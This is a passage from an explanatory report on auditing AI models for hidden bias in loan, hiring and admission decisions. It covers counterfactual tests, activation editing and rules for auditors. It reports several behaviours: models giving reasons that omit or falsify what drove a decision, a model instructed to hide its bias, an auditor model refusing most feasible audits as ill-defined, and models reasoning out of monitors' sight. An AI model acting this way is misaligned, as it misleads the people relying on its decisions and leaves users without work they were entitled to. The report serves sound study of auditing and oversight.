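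*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison for seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests details that might affect the decision. Another writes two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without, and a third rejects details that can't be changed without altering something else. The program then tests whether the decisions differ significantly between versions, using a stricter threshold the more details it tests. If they do, and the model's reasoning cites the detail in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped, the program reports a hidden influence.

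Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed between versions.

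The program also found influences that the researchers had not specified in advance. Several models were more likely to approve loan applications that suggested good English, and one favored job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. A person still has to judge whether such preferences are unfair.

A mention of race in a model's reasoning does not prove that race affected the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Some of Grok's loan responses noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. The program counts these as mentions, so it could miss a model that denies using race but uses it anyway.

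To test the program, the researchers instructed a model to favour or disfavour certain applicants and to hide this in its reasoning. The program found 34 of the 40 hidden biases (85%) and correctly set aside all 40 biases that the model had been told to state openly. The test did not include unbiased models, so it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for them. A bias that comes from an instruction may also be easier to find than one learned in training.

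The mortgage study shows that stated reasons can also be plainly false. Llama-Open-Finance-8B gave credit history as a reason for about half of its refusals in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, although the prompts contained no credit history. It did so for 52.6% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 45.9% of the others. An auditor can catch such errors just by checking each reason against the application.

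Mistral-7B refused the two versions almost equally often, but it gave "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, compared with 7.7% for the mostly white neighbourhoods. A lender that passed these reasons on would have trouble meeting Regulation B's requirement that reasons be specific. An audit of approval rates alone would have missed the problem. Instructions against bias made the use of "Other" more unequal in all four models.

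### Whether access to the weights helps

In Liu and Yang's experiments with simulated patients, GPT-6 Astra needed a calculation tool more than it needed the weights. Without the tool, it became unreliable at recovering planted relationships as the networks grew:

| What the auditor had | Weights in the network | Relationships recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, no tools | 353 | 12 of 12 |
| Weights, no tools | 1,217 | 5 of 6 |
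| Weights, no tools | 3,457 | 8 of 12 |
| Weights and a calculation tool | 353 to 38,401 | 27 of 27 |
| Predictions and a calculation tool | 3,457 to 38,401 | 12 of 12 |

Without tools, GPT-6 Astra sometimes worked out how the network behaved near one average patient and wrongly assumed it behaved the same way for everyone. A tool let it test the network on thousands of patients.

The auditor's instructions also affected the results. When told only to answer the user's request, GPT-6 Astra declined 17 of 21 attempts to audit or repair a network without tools, usually arguing that the task was not precisely defined. It stopped refusing when the instructions included a paragraph telling it to make reasonable choices and state them. An organisation that uses a language model as an auditor should therefore record refusals separately from audits that found nothing.

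Nusrat and Nusrat found that weights were useful for repairing flaws but offered little advantage in detecting them. Claude Opus 5.5 corrected all 16 flaws that it had found by reading weights, changing a median of three of the 433 numbers in a network. A simple statistic chosen for each type of flaw found 15 of the same 16, and an audit by test requests took two to three minutes, often much less time than reading the weights.

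A language model with seven billion weights has about 180,000 times as many weights as the largest network in Liu and Yang's study, and nobody can test a representative sample of everything people might type into it. Results from a network with 20 inputs are therefore weak evidence that queries are enough to audit a language model.

Access to a language model's internals did help Karvonen and Marks with the hiring gaps. As a language model reads a résumé, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers compared average activations for text about Black and white people, and for text about men and women, to find the directions in which they differed. They then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint along each direction:

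$$v' = v - \sum_d \left(\langle v, u_d\rangle - b_d\right)u_d$$

Here $u_d$ is the direction for race or sex, $\langle v, u_d\rangle$ is the activation's position along it, and $b_d$ is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 3 and 1, the edit sets every position to 2.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test on four open models, and usually to below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit also reduced the preference for candidates from historically Black colleges, even though the separate text used to find the directions contained no college affiliations. This is good evidence that the models inferred race from the college, which queries alone could not have shown so directly.

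Finding one useful direction is much easier than explaining a whole model. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks completely, which has proved difficult. On 3 December 2026, the team said it now concentrates on work likely to improve safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

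One of Anthropic's reasons is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the team expects that reading their outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems. This bears directly on audits that rely on a model's stated reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Anthropic already runs monitors that translate internal activity into text, but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

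### Working rules

Six rules follow from the audits of both small networks and language models:

1. Report fidelity by subgroup. One of Liu and Yang's networks put the log-odds of death 1.6 too low for women farmers over 65, who made up 4% of patients. Suppose a surrogate missed this error but matched the network perfectly for everyone else. If the network's log-odds had a standard deviation of 1.5, the surrogate's overall R-squared would still be 0.95.

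2. Confirm each finding on the audited model. In the blinded test on stroke patients, 60% of the reported problems that the researchers could check failed. For a language model, the auditor should use the exact prompt that the organisation uses, because a company description was enough to change Karvonen and Marks's results.

3. Count false alarms on healthy models. In Nusrat and Nusrat's study, one false alarm led to an edit that turned 2,018 correct decisions into wrong ones. A handful of healthy models is not enough to measure the rate. An auditor needs about 59 audits of healthy models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

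4. Plant known flaws, including small ones, before relying on an audit method. The six biases that Arcuschin and colleagues' program missed exposed a weakness in the program itself, which had mistaken ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the bias.

5. Retest after every repair, on the system that will run it. Some of Nusrat and Nusrat's repaired networks contained very large weights. They worked in the original tests, but in 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use for speed, most of them sent every radiotherapy request to automated planning, including all those that needed a physicist.

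6. Settle beforehand who must act, and on what result. A lender can rewrite a prompt or remove a field, but it can't edit the activations of a model that it reaches only through another company's service, so its contract should oblige the developer to help. The parties should also agree on how much accuracy a repair may cost, which Upstart and its monitor were still disputing when the monitorship ended.
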